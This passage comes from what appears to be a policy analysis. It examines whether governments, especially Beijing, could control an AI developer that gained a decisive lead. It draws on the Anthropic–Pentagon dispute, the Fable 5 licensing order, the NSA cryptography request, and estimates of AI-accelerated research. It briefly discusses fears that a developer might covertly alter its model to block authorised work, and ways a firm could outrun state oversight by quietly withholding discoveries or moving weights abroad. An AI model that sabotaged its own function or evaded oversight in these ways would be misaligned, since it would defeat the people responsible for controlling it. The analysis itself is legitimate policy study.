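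Under the ban, Pentagon offices had up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). This suggests that officials expected replacing Claude to take months. They also kept negotiating, and one told the company that the two sides were very close. The Cairo Review notes early-June reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the government seems to have kept using the firm's most valuable model while punishing the firm.

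Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, with different results. A judge in San Francisco blocked the wider ban within weeks, but the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's label. According to MeriTalk, the company lost its Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies. In August the San Francisco judge ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In September the appeals court upheld the label under a different law by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing.

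Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has clearly given way. Anthropic lost a large customer by keeping its two restrictions, while the Pentagon has not dropped its demand and, at least officially, no longer has Claude. Building the AI gave Anthropic no technical way to enforce the restrictions, which existed only in a contract. Once the Pentagon had installed Claude, Anthropic could not see how officials used it or stop them.

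The appeals court's majority accepted a different fear, that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Gregory Katsas, whom Huamani (2026) quotes in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, thought this fear was reasonable. The San Francisco judge found no evidence of such a plan, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. Chinese officials could fear the same of a developer that defied them. If they could not tell whether its model had been sabotaged, they might stop using it even if it were the best available, and the firm would lose the protection their dependence had given it.

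### The Fable 5 restriction

In June the US government showed that it could stop Anthropic from selling its best models. Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, without the voluntary testing set out in that month's executive order, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). The Commerce Department responded by requiring a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model.

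*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The order was easy to enforce because officials only had to check whether the service was still running, which did not require them to understand the model.

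The reason for the order is disputed. FDD presents it as a reaction to the skipped testing. According to Anthropic, officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but they gave the company no details. The Cairo Review says Amazon's cloud business, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, reportedly alerted the government. A Chinese developer that rents its machines from Alibaba could be exposed in the same way, since Alibaba may notice a problem and report it.

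Anthropic obeyed the order at once. After three weeks of talks, the department lifted all the restrictions, which had been hurting American exports and allies. Officials may still have got what they wanted, because several AI executives reportedly came to believe that they had to give the government early access and consult it before big releases, although no law required this. The order may have changed how every leading American developer prepares a launch.

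### The request to pause cryptography research

The disagreement over cryptography is the best evidence of what happens when a firm knows something a security agency needs to know. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and told the government. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google also described unexpectedly fast progress, and that the companies thought they could plausibly break some encryption with enough computing power. The news alarmed the NSA, partly because China might steal the work.

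*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the agency asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. On 5 December the companies published a joint statement that announced no pause (Anthropic, 2026). They defended testing for cryptographic weaknesses as good practice and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

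Calling this a refusal would be too strong, because VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused, and they might have done so without announcing it. The NSA has also disputed the reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The public record shows a bargain in which the government got secrecy and a say over timing, and the companies kept at least the formal right to continue.

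The NSA had expertise of its own. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models, and says the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them without announcing it. The NSA employs many mathematicians, so it could also understand what the companies told it, and may already have known some of the weaknesses. A Chinese ministry would be in a weaker position if it had to ask a rival developer to explain the discovery.

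### How far the cases apply to China

| Conflict | What the government could not do for itself | What it threatened | Who gave way | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Tax and defend Bengal | To withhold loans and rewrite the charter | The Company, in steps | 85 years |
| Wagner | Find enough assault troops; fight deniably in Africa | To absorb the force, then to prosecute its leaders | Wagner | A day; two months until Prigozhin's death |
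| SpaceX, 2025 | Fly astronauts to the space station | To cancel contracts | Musk first; Trump did not follow through | Hours |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Build a model as good as Claude | A ban, or compulsory supply | Neither so far | Unresolved after nine months |
| Fable 5 | Find and fix a release problem alone | Licences for all foreign use | Anthropic at once, then the government | Three weeks |
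| Cryptography | Match the labs' rate of discovery, it seems | Nothing in public | Unclear | Weeks |

Whether the government had a substitute mattered more in these conflicts than how good the firm or force was. Hegseth could ban a model he called "exquisite" because other companies would sell him theirs, while NASA had no other American spacecraft for its crews. Beijing has substitutes as long as several Chinese developers remain close in capability. It would lack one, as NASA did, only if a single developer pulled far ahead, and it would then have the same reason as NASA to help the others catch up.

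The San Francisco judge stopped the US government from taking away Anthropic's other federal customers and its business with defence contractors, although the courts did not make the Pentagon buy Claude again. In the inequality, such a ruling lowers L, the loss the firm faces. A Chinese developer could not expect such a ruling from courts that the Party directs, so it would have to weigh the full threatened loss.

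Anthropic also had public support. Clearinghouse lists court filings on its side from 149 former judges, retired military officers, industry groups and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. Chinese engineers at a competing firm would take a serious risk by signing anything similar. But publicity makes it embarrassing for a government to back down, and Chinese officials can drop a demand privately. The lack of known cases in which a Chinese AI firm successfully refused an order is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that none has.

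None of these organisations could out-think the state in every area. The Company knew more than ministers did about Bengal but misjudged its own finances. Prigozhin commanded experienced troops but badly misjudged how other commanders would react. Anthropic's models were ahead in some kinds of hacking and mathematics, but the company did not foresee, or could not prevent, the order that took Fable 5 offline. A firm with much better foresight would probably avoid marching on a capital or threatening a president in public. It would be more likely to lobby, delay and give up a little at a time, as the Company did in its best years, and outsiders might not recognise this as defiance.

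A firm with decisive AI capability could also keep its discoveries from the state. The NSA could ask for a pause only because Anthropic and OpenAI had told the government about the weaknesses they had found. Otherwise, the agency might not have learned of them until its own mathematicians found them or someone exploited them.

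## Would a decisive lead arrive faster than the party-state could react?

A developer that kept its discoveries to itself would gain time before officials noticed and acted. What it could do with that time would depend on how far its AI improved, which could be a long way if AI speeds up AI research.

### How AI could speed up its own improvement

An AI system that writes code and designs experiments helps its developer build a better system, which can then do the same work faster. If this loop is strong enough, progress accelerates even without new chips. A 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, tries to estimate how far the loop could go once AI can do all of a developer's research. The answer depends mainly on three quantities:

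- how much faster software improves when AI first takes over the research, which the paper puts between 2 and 32 times;
- r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles, which it puts between 0.4 and 3.6; and
- how much better software can get before it reaches a limit, which it puts between 6 and 16 factors of ten.

The value of r decides whether progress speeds up or dies out. When software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next improvement is also harder to find. In a simple version of the model, each doubling takes

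2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2, the middle of the range, that is 0.89. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) would take about six months. With r = 3.6 they would take two and a half months. With r = 0.4 each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last, and the fourth alone would need nearly two years.

The paper gives these chances that better software alone would compress several years of progress into a short period:

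| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 20% | 10% |

Forethought uses "a year's worth of progress" to mean what the field has recently gained in a year from more chips and better software together. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the paper does too little to stress how crude its estimates are. The objection is fair, because the range for r includes both a loop that fizzles out and one that runs away, and the percentages depend heavily on how the modellers spread their uncertainty across that range.

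The main objection to a fast lead from automated research is that automating researchers leaves two bottlenecks: training a system from scratch takes months, and testing a new idea often takes a lot of compute. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, conclude that a developer might find ways around both. It could test ideas on small models, for example, or keep improving an existing model, as Alibaba did when Qwen3.8-Max spent a month improving itself.

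A formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt shows how much a shortage of chips might slow the loop. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to estimate the pace of software progress as proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research. If AI multiplied a firm's labour by ten and its research compute stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. On this estimate the bottleneck takes away much of the gain but leaves a large acceleration.

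### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, takes no payment for the work, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. The team estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

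METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different ways of analysing the test scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4 estimate: the scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

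METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Readers can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli thinks AI's own share is below half. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a reason to give them more chips, and some of the faster progress then comes from the chips.

AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace at which capability improves, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so software has to improve two to three times as fast. If research labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the present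 figure is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The continuing acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. Outsiders would therefore have had trouble seeing it, and a Chinese ministry that judged a developer by its products could miss a similar acceleration.

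Even insiders may recognise the change late. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models the company had on 15 July had already crossed it. METR published that view on 5 November, almost four months later, after Anthropic had invited it in and given it unusually close access.

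The acceleration may also be uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on several measures, apparently since the first reasoning models in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A firm might therefore overtake the state's hackers quickly and its political analysts much more slowly.

### Research taste

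Developers also need to know which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI judges this by giving 20 models eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code every time. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

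Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it needed less than half as much chip time to reach the same score. The uncertainty in that estimate is wide (1.15 to 4.37), but the trend is clearer. The leading models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

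Other results from the same study suggest a weaker loop. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality, and it found none with a genuinely new component. Two models also did about half as well when they had to devise their own measure of progress, although that test covered only four problems. AI has become much quicker at reaching good results by known methods, but a firm might need new methods to pull far ahead of competitors who already use the known ones.

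### Why Chinese developers may gain less

A developer with few chips has to divide them between experiments, AI researchers and paying customers. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). DeepSeek's record autumn funding round of roughly $16 billion would cover less than five months of spending at that rate.

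Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If DeepSeek has a thirty-sixth of an American competitor's compute and both firms devote the same share of it to research, DeepSeek's software would improve about a fifth as fast with equal labour. It would need about 19 times as much labour to keep up, and AI labour also requires chips. In practice, Chinese developers have stayed closer than the formula predicts, partly because they can use ideas others have already tested, an advantage a Chinese firm would lose if it took the lead.

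Better research taste matters more when chips are scarce, since doubling it has the same effect as doubling chip speed. But the three-month doubling describes only the world's leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn tested Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and two Moonshot models but excluded them from the trend because none was at the frontier when it was released. A Chinese model four months behind on this trend would need about 2.5 times the leader's compute to get the same result.

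American export controls could widen the gap. Moonshot reportedly expects its major releases to come half as often if it loses its rented foreign chips. If its rate of progress also halved while Anthropic's stayed at twice its old pace, Anthropic's speed relative to Moonshot's would be four times what it was. A feedback loop strong enough to surprise Beijing is therefore more likely to appear first in California than in China.

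### Could one Chinese firm pull away from the others?

The lead among Chinese developers changed at least four times between January 2025 and February 2026. DeepSeek's R1 was the country's best open-weight model at the start of that period, and by the end Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu had each taken the lead among them on Artificial Analysis's index. MiniMax held it for ten days in the autumn of 2025, until Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking.

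The gaps have stayed small since then. In early December 2026 MiniMax and Moonshot were five points ahead of Zhipu. The top American score had just risen by more than five points in little over a month, so the order could soon change again. In hacking, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Zhipu's best model in July, and by October a DeepSeek model was ahead of Moonshot's newest release on Moonshot's own test.

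These comparisons cover released models, so a developer with a much better internal model would look the same on the index.

A fast enough loop could also turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two firms follow the same path with r = 1.2, and one starts a month behind. When the leader finishes its first doubling, the other firm is one doubling behind, so the leader's software is twice as efficient. When the leader finishes its tenth, the other firm is about two and a half doublings behind, so the leader's software is about six times as efficient. The gap in efficiency grows even though the delay is still one month, because software now improves much more in a month.

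Chinese developers can catch up with one another because they publish weights and methods, hire each other's staff and buy from the same few chip suppliers. If one firm stopped publishing and kept its staff from leaving, the gap could grow, but the firm would still need chips. The large platforms are better placed to get them than the start-ups, particularly Alibaba, which has its own cloud and chip company. Beijing could also create a leader by giving one firm the others' compute, as in ChinaTalk's closed scenario.

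### How fast Beijing has reacted

Beijing has sometimes acted against technology companies within days. DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021, although the CAC had reportedly urged it to wait. Two days later the CAC announced a cybersecurity review and stopped DiDi from signing up new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app. Existing customers could still book rides, so the order hurt the company without cutting off millions of passengers.

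The CAC took much longer to establish what DiDi had done. It finished its investigation in July 2022, more than a year after the listing, and fined the company about 8 billion yuan for misusing personal data. DiDi could not sign up new users again until January 2023.

The table compares this case with four others.

| Case | What started the clock | What the state did | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | Jack Ma's speech, 24 October 2020 | Stopped the listing, 3 November | 10 |
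| DiDi | New York listing, 30 June 2021 | Ordered the app's removal, 4 July | 4 |
| Generative AI rules | Release of ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Published a draft, 11 April 2023; final rules in force, 15 August | 132; 258 |
| Manus | Sale to Meta announced, 29 December 2025 | Prohibited the deal, 27 April 2026 | 119 |
| Export catalogue | Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, 7 April 2026 | Published a draft, 16 October | 192 |

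Officials stopped Ant and DiDi within days. Both companies had announced what they planned to do and when, and an existing regulator could stop them with a single order. New rules for a new capability took months, because officials had to decide what the technology was, consult companies and settle disagreements between ministries. The Manus deal took about four months even though it was a single sale with a known buyer.

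The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Measured from Manus's move to Singapore in July 2025, the state's response took nine months. ChatGPT was not officially available in China, so officials may have seen no need to hurry. They also had some control before the rules were ready. Baidu, for instance, kept its Ernie chatbot in limited testing until August 2023.

DiDi's case shows that officials can draft a rule quickly when they have existing rules to build on. Ten days after DiDi's listing, the CAC proposed extending the review rules it had issued the year before, so that any company holding data on more than a million users would have to pass a security review before listing abroad. But the new version did not take effect until February 2022, seven and a half months after the listing.

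### What a delay would let through

If AI improves at twice its old pace, a six-month delay allows as much progress as a year used to bring. Over METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, the same delay allows 8 to 18 months' worth. The table also includes a much faster case, in which a firm makes three years' progress in four months, or nine times the old pace. Forethought's paper gives this case a 40% chance once AI can do all the research.

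| Delay | At the old pace | At twice the pace | At nine times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days, as with DiDi | 4 days | 8 days | 5 weeks |
| 4 months, as with Manus | 4 months | 8 months | 3 years |
| 6 months, as with the export catalogue | 6 months | 1 year | 4.5 years |

If AI progress ran at twice the old pace, a rule that took the state six months to write would be behind by what used to be a year of progress. Officials could manage this by revising the rule more often. At nine times the old pace, the rule might describe nothing that the leading firm still used. The export catalogue's size limits already risk becoming outdated if developers learn to get more from smaller models.

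The state could react late and still succeed, because a firm that gained a year's lead while officials consulted would still have the same buildings and most of the same staff when they finished. The delay matters most if the firm uses it to do something the state can't undo. It could publish its weights in an afternoon, send a copy abroad in a few hours or get three key people onto a plane. Each of these takes far less than six months, so a state that relied on writing a new rule first would be too slow even at the old pace of progress.

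### The case for a fast state

American developers have so far given Beijing considerable warning. Mythos appeared in April 2026, and the first Chinese model that may come close, M4, followed about eight months later. In between, the commerce ministry drafted the export catalogue and required firms to register transfers of listed technology. The ministry was slow relative to the American frontier, but it had at least a first version of its controls ready before M4 appeared.

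This warning would disappear if a Chinese firm took the world lead, and shrink if American developers kept their best models secret. Chinese leaders seem to want a warning system of their own. In the July speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for "risk early warning, and emergency response", in ChinaTalk's translation. A month earlier, Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at the NDRC, also stressed prevention. So far there is little public sign of such a system at work. One of ChinaTalk's contributors thought Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had come out as quietly as Kimi K3.

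Beijing has other powers that it can use without writing new rules. The commerce ministry's registration requirement took effect the day the ministry published the draft catalogue. The police could seize a model under the Data Security Law, and a cloud company could disconnect the model's developer after a phone call. Deciding what to do was the slow part of the Manus case, but a leadership that felt threatened might decide much faster.

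Officials could also act before they understood the problem, as the CAC did with DiDi. They could freeze a developer's large training runs for a month while inspectors found out what it had built. Let w be the chance that a warning is real, D the damage from waiting if it is, and F the cost of a freeze. Freezing makes sense when

w × D > F.

If the freeze would do 10 units of harm and waiting through a real breakaway would do 200, officials should act on any warning that has more than a 5% chance of being right. These numbers are invented, but they show why a cautious state might not wait for proof.

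Officials could instead slow a developer by cutting its research compute, which Tadepalli favours as a target for regulation. By Greenblatt's formula, they would have to cut compute by about 79% to bring a doubled pace of research back to normal, if the firm's research labour stayed the same. A smaller cut would probably be enough, because it would also reduce the labour, much of which would be AI running on the same chips. Officials could do this without understanding the research, but they would need to know where the chips were.

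Even a quick response depends on a warning, and the developer's competitors are among the most likely sources. They would benefit from a freeze whether or not the warning was true. If officials acted on every suspicion with a 5% chance of being right, up to 19 freezes in 20 could hit a firm that had done nothing unusual. With each one, China would lose a month of that firm's research while American developers kept working.
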